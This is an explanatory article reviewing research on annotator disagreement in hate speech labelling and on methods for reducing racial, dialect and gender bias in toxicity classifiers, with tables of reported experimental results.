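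The outcome also depends on who is on the panel. If 40% of a large pool of annotators would call the bikes comment hateful, a majority of a random panel of three will do so about 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). Two nearly identical comments with separate panels would get opposite labels about 46% of the time. A view that 10% of the pool holds would be the majority view on only about 3% of panels.

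Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that such contradictions add noise to the training data even when each annotator is consistent. In a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all.

### Soft labels and separate outputs

The simplest alternative is a soft label, which records how the annotators split. The bikes comment becomes one-third hateful, and training pushes the classifier's output toward one third instead of zero. A soft label shows how many annotators objected but not which ones. With three annotators, it is also a rough estimate of how much of the pool would object. If 40% would, 22% of panels would contain no objector.

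Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a classifier that models each annotator separately. It processes every post with one shared language model, then has a separate output for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. For a new post, it predicts each annotator's label and takes the majority. The researchers tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled, usually three per post.

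| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 21 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22 minutes |

The shared model had the best F1, but only by about two points, and it achieved this by flagging fewer posts. It raised fewer false alarms than the majority-label model but missed more hate speech. A platform concerned mostly with missed hate speech might prefer the majority-label model.

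The separate outputs also measure uncertainty. An even split means the model predicts that people would disagree, and the variance across the outputs tracked real disagreement better than the usual confidence scores did. This variance averaged 0.199 for false positives, close to the maximum of 0.25, compared with 0.040 for harmless posts that the model classified correctly. A platform could use it to send uncertain removals to moderators.

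Modelling each annotator with a separate output requires many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas crowd workers often label 20 or so. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, found that separate outputs worked less well than other methods on two datasets with few labels per annotator. An alternative is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperformed both majority labels and individual models, and took fewer resources to train than modelling every annotator.

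### Jury learning

Predicting each annotator's label still leaves the question of whose label should decide. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator choose. Their system works as follows:

1. The operator fills 12 seats by specifying the jurors' characteristics, for example six women and six men, with four of the 12 Black.
2. The system draws annotators from the dataset who fit the seats.
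3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's groups and that annotator's past ratings. The technique comes from film recommendation systems.
4. It averages the 12 predictions, repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

The operator can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women for posts about women, or ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

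On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier was worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's annotators, and they changed 14% of the classifications. There was no agreed standard for checking whether the new decisions were better. The jurors are also simulations of people who never saw the comment, so including a group in a jury does not let its members take part in the decision.

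### The Rasch model

Another approach treats some disagreement as a difference in strictness, which statistics can remove. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using the Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol later applied to language models. For a yes-or-no question, the formula becomes

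log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ − α

Here p is the probability that an annotator answers yes, θ the comment's hatefulness, δ the question's difficulty and α the annotator's severity. "Does this call for violence?" is more difficult than "Is this disrespectful?" because a comment has to be more hateful before annotators say yes.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.5 and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. For an annotator with a severity of −1, the log odds of saying yes are 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance. For an annotator with a severity of 2, the log odds are −1 and the chance is 27%. The model therefore predicts that these two will often disagree, and it can still give the comment a single score.

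The model can separate a comment's severity from its annotators' severity only if annotators rate some of the same comments. Kennedy's team gave each person 26 comments, six from a common reference set and 20 chosen to cover the range from supportive to violent. Four people rated each comment outside the reference set. The team then used the answers to place each comment on a continuous scale from support for a group, through neutral remarks, to calls for genocide.

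Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators don't need to agree, as long as each is consistent. But the formula gives each annotator a single severity value for all kinds of posts. In the attitudes study, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and swearing as more offensive, than liberals did. A single severity value would average these tendencies and correct for neither. Sachdeva and Boudol's extra term for the target group is one way to deal with this.

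### Disputed posts in HateXplain

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested whether soft labels and separate outputs help on posts that annotators dispute. They used HateXplain, in which three annotators labelled each post. The annotators disagreed about 950 of the roughly 1,900 test posts. In 405 of these cases (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was "offensive" or "hate speech".

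The workers disagreed on 68% of the posts with an offensive majority label, 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of the normal ones. Some of this is expected because "offensive" lies between the other two categories, so workers can disagree in either direction. At least one worker considered each of the other 545 disputed posts normal, so the boundary between hateful and offensive accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but less than half.

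The team trained three versions of a BERT classifier and compared their predictions with the majority labels.

| | Majority label | Soft label | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an offensive majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
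| Average confidence in errors on hateful/offensive disputes | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy, and separate outputs reduced it on disputed posts. The only clear improvement was that the classifier with separate outputs gave much lower confidence scores when it was wrong, which would help a platform that sends uncertain posts to moderators.

The test counts the majority label as correct, but when annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen one of the three matches the majority only 67% of the time. A score of 58% is therefore closer to human performance than it seems. The version with separate outputs also averaged its predictions for 106 annotators, which restores much of the majority's influence. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this. They could not test jury learning because HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

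A fairer test of soft labels is whether a classifier predicts how annotators' votes split. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this on HateXplain in *Disagreeing Rationales*, using two methods that also train on the words annotators highlighted as evidence. With Eilertsen and colleagues' method, soft labels and highlights reduced the distance between predicted and actual votes from 0.180 to 0.118, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one point. With the other method, the distance rose from 0.125 to 0.139. The same pattern appeared in a Portuguese dataset, so the benefit seems to depend on the training method.

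It is also unclear how many of the disagreements are real. Muhumuza's team found that 58% of annotator pairs who chose different labels shared more than half of their highlighted words. They take this as a sign that the annotators read the post in the same way but applied different thresholds. That is plausible, but a careless annotator would also highlight an obvious slur, and Eilertsen and colleagues' reviewers found many labels in this test set problematic.

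Muhumuza's team wants to label posts on a graded scale instead of as either offensive or hateful, and to recruit annotators from the communities that posts target. They warn that reading abuse about themselves could harm these annotators, and say that recruiting them requires proper pay, mental-health support and freedom to decline.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) has better evidence that its annotators were paying attention. Its dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled that dialect's comments as sexist or not. Every annotator scored at least 95% on hidden check items with clear answers. When annotators saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93% of the time. They still disagreed on 34% of the comments, and the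 share labelled sexist ranged from 33% to 55% among the Moroccan annotators.

Fine-tuned Arabic classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that annotators disagreed about, compared with 9% to 23% of those they labelled unanimously. Their overall F1 scores were close (77 for the better classifier and 80 for GPT-5.6 Terra), but they tended to make opposite errors. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false positives. Many of these were comments giving religious advice about modesty, such as one saying that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice, which all three Egyptian annotators had considered acceptable. The classifiers more often missed sexism that contained no insults, such as the claim that a wife's duty is obedience.

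Soft labels again barely improved the overall score. They moved the classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. Bazaid and Zubiaga attribute this to the classifiers making less extreme predictions on all comments. None of the models could reliably predict which comments people would dispute. The best had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing and about 0.60 for a simple word-based model. This makes the Gab study's measure of doubt look less dependable for choosing posts for human review.

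### When annotators' demographics help

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found no significant improvement in predicting individual annotators' labels when layers for demographic groups were added to a toxicity model. Information about an annotator's age, race or politics should improve such predictions if groups see hate differently. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of a group.

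Zhang and Çöltekin dispute this finding, using the same toxicity data. They argue that a single attribute provides too little information, so they combined education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and other details. Their best model had an F1 of 64.5, compared with 54.3 for separate outputs without demographics. On hate speech, the figures were 72.5 and 60.8. However, most of the annotators in their test data also appeared in the training data. So many details may almost identify a person, in which case the model could be learning individual habits more than group views.

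Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, avoided this problem by testing on annotators the model had never seen. They divided the Measuring Hate Speech data into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways and compared models with and without demographics. Demographics helped most when:

- annotators mostly agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data
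- the labels included an "unclear" category, which captured much of the disagreement
- there was plenty of training data
- the test annotators had combinations of characteristics that also occurred in training

The gain from using annotators' demographics was small even under favourable conditions. In one example, AUC rose from 64.7 to 66.0 out of 100, and it fell slightly when the researchers shuffled the demographics among the annotators. Under less favourable conditions there was hardly any gain. Describing the annotator in a prompt to three older language models lowered AUC in five of six tests.

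Cai and Zafarani therefore use demographics sparingly. Their model first makes a prediction from the text, and then adds

final score = text score + gate × demographic adjustment

The gate is close to 0 when the text prediction is confident and increases as the prediction becomes less certain. This raised AUC by 0.2 to 0.3 points over text alone on the hate speech data, and by about 2 to 4 points on a smaller set of comments rated for offensiveness.

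### One rule or many views

Those who want to keep annotators' disagreement in the data argue that hate is a contested concept, so there may be no correct label for the majority to find. Gordon and colleagues argue that every classifier reflects some people's judgments over others', and that the developer should openly choose whose judgments to use instead of leaving that choice to whoever signed up to label posts.

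A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and its users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. Prescriptive labelling serves that purpose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* observes that strict guidelines produce agreement on cases that would otherwise be open to discussion. Platforms have guidelines in order to get this agreement, but people who disagree with the guidelines may have had no say in them.

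The case for one rule is stronger when a platform enforces its policy. Jury learning also produces a single decision, but users can't know what a simulated jury will decide, whereas they can read a policy before posting. Changing the jury would also change the rule without anyone having to write the change down. Annotators' disagreement is more useful earlier, when a platform is drafting its policy and needs to know which cases divide people and whom a proposed rule would overrule. Even a rule drafted this way will leave some cases unsettled. The three Moroccan annotators worked from the same guidelines, yet one of them labelled far more comments sexist than another did.

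Members of a group also disagree with each other, which complicates giving particular groups more weight, whether on a jury or in drafting a rule. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes this objection about reclaimed slurs, arguing that comparing insiders with outsiders hides the range of attitudes within the communities concerned. Jury learning models individuals for the same reason. When Gordon's team gave their system only the annotators' groups, its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding each person's rating history lowered it to 0.61, which was about two thirds of the total improvement.

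## Controlled experiments in reducing bias

Recruiting different annotators, or modelling each one separately, requires new labels or unusually detailed existing ones. Most developers have a dataset with only one label per post, and researchers have tried many ways to train a less biased classifier on such data. They usually train two classifiers that differ in one respect, such as a few thousand extra training examples, and test both on the same posts. If error rates for different groups are closer together in one classifier than in the other, the change in training is the likely cause.

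*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) draws on 83 publications and divides the methods into 12 types. Most change the training data or the training process, and only three can be applied after training. Half of the 12 types need a protected attribute, such as the author's race, for the posts in the training data, and some of the others need a list of identity terms. Fillies and colleagues did not rerun any experiments, and their main literature search ended in October 2023, too early to include most work on language models.

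### Adding harmless examples

The best-known experiment began with a fault in a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The data contained too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn that it was not toxic in itself.

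Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and selected those with the most imbalanced data. For each selected term, they added harmless text until the share of toxic comments among those containing the term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the type of classifier they used is sensitive to length. Harmless comments containing these terms were scarce, which was the original problem, so the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were.

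Balancing a dataset for a single word can require a lot of extra text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted 868 comments with "gay" in the full dataset, of which 57.4%, or about 498, were toxic, compared with only 9.6% of all comments. Lowering the rate for "gay" to 9.6% would require adding some 4,300 harmless comments with the word, for a total of about 5,190.

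The team also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages to check whether extra text of any kind would help. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 31,866 real comments and 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting identity terms into templates.

| | Original data | Random text added | Balancing text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, real comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
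| AUC, artificial sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of false positive gaps | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Sum of false negative gaps | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

Balancing reduced the false positive gaps by 29% and the false negative gaps by 16%, with almost no loss in performance on real comments. Adding random text did not help. The summed gaps are too large for 51 terms in a single run, so they probably cover all ten runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is still a large bias. The artificial sentences also contained the same terms that the team had balanced, and real posts about gay people are seldom as simple as the templates.

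### Swapping gender words

Auditors swap identity terms to test a classifier, but developers can also use swaps to make training data. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, worked with about 18,000 tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and a follow-up to it. Classifiers trained on this kind of data can call "You are a good woman" sexist. The team tried three remedies:

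- gender swapping, which exchanges male and female words in the training tweets to create additional examples
- word vectors (numerical representations of words) from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes
- training first on the larger Founta dataset, which produced much less gender bias, and then on the sexism data

The table shows the results for one of their three types of neural network. The artificial sentences came in pairs that differed only in gender, and half of the words used to fill them were offensive.

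| Remedy | AUC, real tweets | AUC, artificial sentences | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Founta data first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

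Swapping combined with debiased vectors cut the gaps by 89% and 98%, roughly the paper's headline reduction. But this classifier's AUC on the artificial sentences was only 0.667, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It treated men and women almost equally because it was about equally poor at recognising abuse of either. Using all three remedies left slightly larger gaps but produced a much better classifier, though with the largest drop in performance on real tweets. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the test, since the real test tweets have the same gender bias as the training tweets.

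The benefit also depended on the type of network. In a convolutional network, the same three remedies reduced the gaps by only 64% and 56%. Classifiers trained on the Founta data alone had gaps below 0.05 without any remedy, so using a better dataset worked about as well as the best combination of methods.

Swapping can also produce nonsense, such as "He gives birth", an example from Zhang and colleagues. They consider the method impractical when there are many groups to swap. Swapping can also conflict with other methods. Fillies and colleagues point out that if a developer swaps the gender words and then replaces them all with one neutral token, each swapped copy becomes identical to its original.

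### Filtering and relabelling

Swapping words does not help with dialect bias, because a dialect has no single term to swap. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods that had worked on other language tasks could reduce bias against African American English (AAE). They trained a large classifier on tweets from the Founta dataset, combining the "abusive" and "hateful" labels into one "toxic" label.

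One method, debiased training, trains two models together. The first receives only the suspect feature, here the tweet's estimated dialect, while the second receives the whole text. Because the first model already accounts for what dialect can predict, the second should learn to rely on other features, and only the second is used after training. The other methods filter the training data, keeping a third of the tweets. One, AFLite, removes tweets that simple classifiers easily get right, on the theory that these contain the most misleading cues. Another keeps the tweets that are hardest for the classifier to learn.

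Finally, Zhou and colleagues tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled the original tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and lost its toxic label. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels, or 12%.

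The table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets in the Founta test set, and how often it flagged tweets by survey participants who had reported their race. The participants' tweets have no toxicity labels, so comparing flag rates by race assumes that Black and white authors are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

| Method | F1 | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
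|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Debiased training | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| AFLite filter | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third of the data | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Debiased training and the AFLite filter hardly changed the false positive rate for AAE. Training on only the hardest third of the data lowered it more, but the ratio of flags between Black and white authors rose because flags on white authors' tweets fell by a larger proportion. Randomly discarding two thirds of the data lowered the ratio almost as much as AFLite did. Relabelling gave the best result on both measures, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting the data works better than debiasing a model trained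 on biased data.

The relabelled classifier still flagged Black authors about 50% more often. Three of the researchers checked 50 changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. Rewriting a tweet can also remove the abuse along with the dialect. GPT-3 replaced the N-word with "guy" in one tweet, and the same substitution in a hostile tweet could make real abuse look harmless. Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. They recommend human-written translations and annotators who speak AAE.

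Debiased training worked better for swear words. The classifier flagged 44% of harmless tweets containing swear words, down from 65%, but its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 94% to 90%.

### Weighting the examples

Developers can also balance a dataset without adding or removing anything, by making some examples count more than others in training. Zhang and colleagues give each comment the weight

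weight = share of its label in an unbiased dataset / share of its label among comments with the same identity term

Suppose that 9.6% of comments would be toxic in an unbiased dataset, whichever identity term they contain. Among the comments with "gay", 57.4% are toxic, so each toxic one gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17, and each harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or about 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, which makes the weighted share of toxic comments 9.6%. With these weights, training penalizes an error on a harmless comment with "gay" about 13 times as heavily as an error on a toxic one.

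In experiments on three datasets, this method reduced bias about as well as adding or swapping examples, with little loss of accuracy. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) adjusted a BERT classifier's training data to reduce racial bias, and Zhou and colleagues say this had some effect.

The weights assume that identity terms would not help predict toxicity in a world without prejudice. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption openly, but platforms have to moderate comments in a world where prejudice exists. Crowd workers in Borkan and colleagues' study judged comments about gay people toxic far more often than other comments. A classifier trained as if this difference did not exist may score real attacks on gay people too low. Adding harmless examples until the shares of toxic comments match carries the same risk.

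### Penalising reliance on identity terms

A more targeted approach is to change what training rewards. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty for relying on any of 25 identity terms. (This is Brendan Kennedy, not the Chris Kennedy of the Rasch study.) Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. The new loss is

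total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the identity terms w in the post

Here φ(w) measures how much the word itself contributes to the hate score. To estimate it, the method repeatedly replaces the surrounding words with plausible alternatives and measures the average change in the score when the word is hidden. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 when "Muslim" contributes 2 points to the score and 0.025 when it contributes 0.5 points. Because the surrounding words vary, the classifier can still learn that a word is hateful in certain combinations.

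The team trained BERT classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and compared the penalty with deleting the 25 terms from every post. They measured over-blocking on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the terms but presumably no hate speech outside quotations.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22% |
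| Identity terms deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 10% |

Deleting the terms halved the number of flagged articles, but the classifier also missed more hate because the terms had identified whom a post was attacking. The strong penalty reduced false alarms on news just as much and kept recall at about 69%. Precision fell on Gab, though, so the classifier must have flagged more harmless posts there than it did with ordinary training. With posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty reduced the share of articles flagged from 8% to 5% with little change in F1.

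News articles are an easier test than real harmless posts because they are carefully written and few contain jokes, insults or reclaimed slurs. Kennedy and colleagues also give an example of a post that their method does not solve. Its first sentence reports an insult to Haiti and African countries, and its second says the insult was simply the truth. The hate comes from the combination, since neither sentence attacks anyone through an identity term.

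### Removing signs of dialect

Adversarial training tries to make a classifier unable to tell which dialect a post is in. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used three connected networks. An encoder H turns the tweet x into numbers, a classifier C uses these to predict the toxicity label y, and an adversary D uses the same numbers to predict the dialect label z. After ordinary training of H and C, the method alternates between two steps:

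1. Train the adversary to recognise the dialect, by minimising L(D(H(x)), z).
2. Train the encoder and classifier to predict toxicity while pushing the adversary's answer towards 50%, by minimising α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5).

L is the usual loss for a wrong prediction. The second part of step 2 is about 1.20 when the adversary assigns a 90% probability to a tweet being in AAE, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the adversary assigns both dialects equal probability. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so hiding the dialect had 19 times the weight of predicting toxicity.

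They tested the method on AAE tweets from each training dataset and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's collection, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows how often the classifier wrongly gave AAE tweets each label.

| Training data | Label | Own test tweets: before | After | Blodgett tweets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
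| Founta | Hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The method reduced bias slightly on the Founta data but increased it on the Davidson data. Accuracy fell by about one point on both. Xia and colleagues attribute the Davidson result to the test set, in which annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the classifier also did slightly worse on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets, so the size of the test set cannot fully explain the result. The training data also contains so few harmless AAE tweets that dialect and toxicity may be almost impossible to separate.

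The method also left much of the dialect information in place. The adversary's accuracy fell by 10 points at most, and with longer training, the classifier's accuracy on hate speech dropped sharply.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried the same method on RoBERTa, a stronger language model than Xia and colleagues used. They also tested a simpler method that trains all three networks at once and reverses the adversary's effect on the encoder. Their report appeared online in 2025, but they wrote it in December 2020, so it is not evidence about recent models.

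The researchers first used equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets but kept each dialect's original mix of labels, in which AAE had a higher share of abusive tweets. Neither the adversarial method nor the simpler one reduced the disparity. When they gave both dialects the same mix of labels, both methods lowered the rate of false "abusive" labels for AAE from 10.7% to 8.6%, only slightly below the 8.9% of their first classifier, which had no debiasing. False "hateful" labels for AAE rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with the adversarial method and to 3.4% with the simpler one. This increase would matter more to a platform enforcing a hate speech rule. The researchers count the experiment as a success because the classifier's performance became more similar across dialects, but much of that came from more false positives for white-aligned tweets.

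### Teaching the classifier about dialect

If a classifier can't be made to ignore dialect, training it to recognise dialect might work better. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained one model to detect offensive posts and recognise AAE at the same time. They hoped it would learn to distinguish features of the dialect from signs of abuse. They also trained it on four related questions, such as whether the offence was intentional and whether the post targeted a group. They used about 45,000 online posts, with dialect labels from a separate classifier.

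| Training | Inoffensive AAE posts flagged | Other inoffensive posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Offensiveness and four related questions | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| All of these | 35.3% | 18.9% |

Training the model on dialect helped slightly. Training it on the four related questions helped more, but adding dialect to them removed about half of the gain. The best version also caught slightly more of the offensive posts in both groups than the simplest one did, so it did not reduce false positives by flagging less of everything. But it still flagged inoffensive posts in African American English nearly twice as often as other inoffensive posts. Perhaps training a model to identify whom a post targets, and why, makes it rely less on individual words.

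Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, used a second classifier that specialises in AAE:

1. A general BERT classifier checks every tweet. If it finds nothing wrong, the tweet stays up.
2. If the general classifier flags the tweet, a dialect model estimates whether it is in AAE.
3. If it is, the specialist makes the final decision. Otherwise the flag stands.

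The specialist was trained first on a large collection of unlabelled tweets by Black authors, then on the labelled AAE tweets. It can remove flags but never add them, so the system can reduce over-blocking of AAE but can also increase under-blocking. The table compares the system with the general classifier alone on four sets of data, two of which combine several datasets.

| Data | Harmless AAE tweets flagged: before | After | Toxic or hateful AAE tweets missed: before | After |
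|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, toxic | 31% | 26% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta, toxic | 23% | 18% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Combined, toxic | 30% | 28% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Combined, hate speech only | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52% | 80% |

For toxicity, the system raised fewer false alarms and missed few additional toxic tweets. For hate speech, it missed 80% of the hateful tweets in African American English (AAE), up from 52%. A platform using it would have avoided a few wrongful removals of Black speakers' posts but left up most of the hate written in their dialect, some of which targets other Black people. The overall F1 score fell slightly, from 52.2 to 51.6, because only about 5% of the tweets were in AAE.

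Halevy and colleagues interpret a rise in missed tweets more favourably. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a classifier without their bias will label those tweets harmless, and the test will count them as missed toxicity. They examined 17 AAE tweets that the system had supposedly misclassified and judged the original label wrong for six. But two of the others were real attacks on Black people that the general classifier had detected and the specialist had missed. Seventeen tweets are also too few to show that bad labels explain most of the rise from 52% to 80%.

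### Changing the decision

The last opportunity to reduce bias comes after the classifier has scored a post. Hardt and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each group, which requires no retraining, but there is little evidence on how well this works for hate speech. Fillies and colleagues include changing a model's predictions in their taxonomy, but their table of hate speech experiments lists no study that tried it.

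Spliethöver and colleagues' simplest classifier flagged 37% of inoffensive posts in African American English (AAE), compared with 19% of other inoffensive posts. A platform could close this gap by setting a separate, higher threshold for AAE, but the classifier would then catch fewer offensive AAE posts than the 92% it caught at the original threshold.

Many of the posts the platform labelled as AAE would be mislabelled, because few posts are in AAE. Spliethöver and colleagues' dialect classifier recognised 74% of AAE tweets and wrongly identified 19% of other tweets as AAE. Only about 2% of the tweets in their full test data were in AAE. Out of 100,000 tweets with that mix, the classifier would correctly identify 1,480 of the 2,000 in AAE and wrongly identify 18,620 others. Only about 7% of the tweets given the special threshold would then be in AAE. The platform could require more certainty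 before applying the threshold, but it would then reach fewer AAE speakers.

Fillies and colleagues note that many datasets lack protected attributes, that recording them raises privacy concerns, and that regulations may hold an operator responsible for using them. Some people also object that treating groups differently is "reverse discrimination". The adversarial and multitask methods partly avoid these problems because they use dialect labels only in training, and the finished classifier needs only the text. Halevy and colleagues' system must estimate the dialect of every tweet it flags, so it faces much the same objections as a separate threshold.

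### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

With a language model, developers can try to reduce bias by rewriting the prompt, which is far cheaper than retraining. But Chance and Chang's note about reclaimed slurs and Okpala and Cheng's information about dialect both had unwanted effects. Even a prompt change that seems certain to help one group therefore needs testing on both that group's hateful posts and its harmless ones.

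Developers can also put labelled examples in the prompt or use them to fine-tune a model (train it further). Spliethöver and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with published results from 2022 for a language model that had examples in its prompt. For offensiveness, the prompted model had an F1 score of 82 and the best fine-tuned one 88. For sexual content, the scores were 41 and 76. Current language models are much more capable, so the difference may have shrunk or disappeared. The comparison does not measure bias, because the earlier study's individual predictions were not available to break down by dialect.

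Muscato and colleagues got mixed results from training on explanations, which were words that annotators had highlighted. Their goal was to match the annotators' votes, which is different from treating groups equally, because a classifier can reproduce annotators' prejudices along with their reasons.

### Why gains disappear

Some fairness measures give good results for useless classifiers, such as one that gives every post the same answer. Halevy and colleagues apparently got such classifiers when they tested MinDiff, a method that penalises differences between the scores of two groups. On the combined hate speech data, the average error rates suggest that the MinDiff classifier flagged every tweet in six of the ten training runs and no tweets in the other four. Error rates were identical for both dialects in every run.

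Test sets also contain very few of the posts that matter most. In the Founta data that Halevy and colleagues used for testing, only about 17 AAE tweets had a harmless label, so the improvement from 23% to 18% is less than one tweet per run. The error rates that Zhou and colleagues report for harmless tweets with slurs or similar terms change in steps of one fourteenth, so their test set probably had only 14 such tweets. Neither experiment can show much about how a method would treat thousands of harmless posts by Black or gay users.

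A third difficulty is that test labels share the bias of the training labels. Zhou and colleagues' classifier lost 0.7 points of F1 when trained on relabelled data, but some of its apparent errors may have been correct classifications of harmless tweets that annotators had mislabelled.

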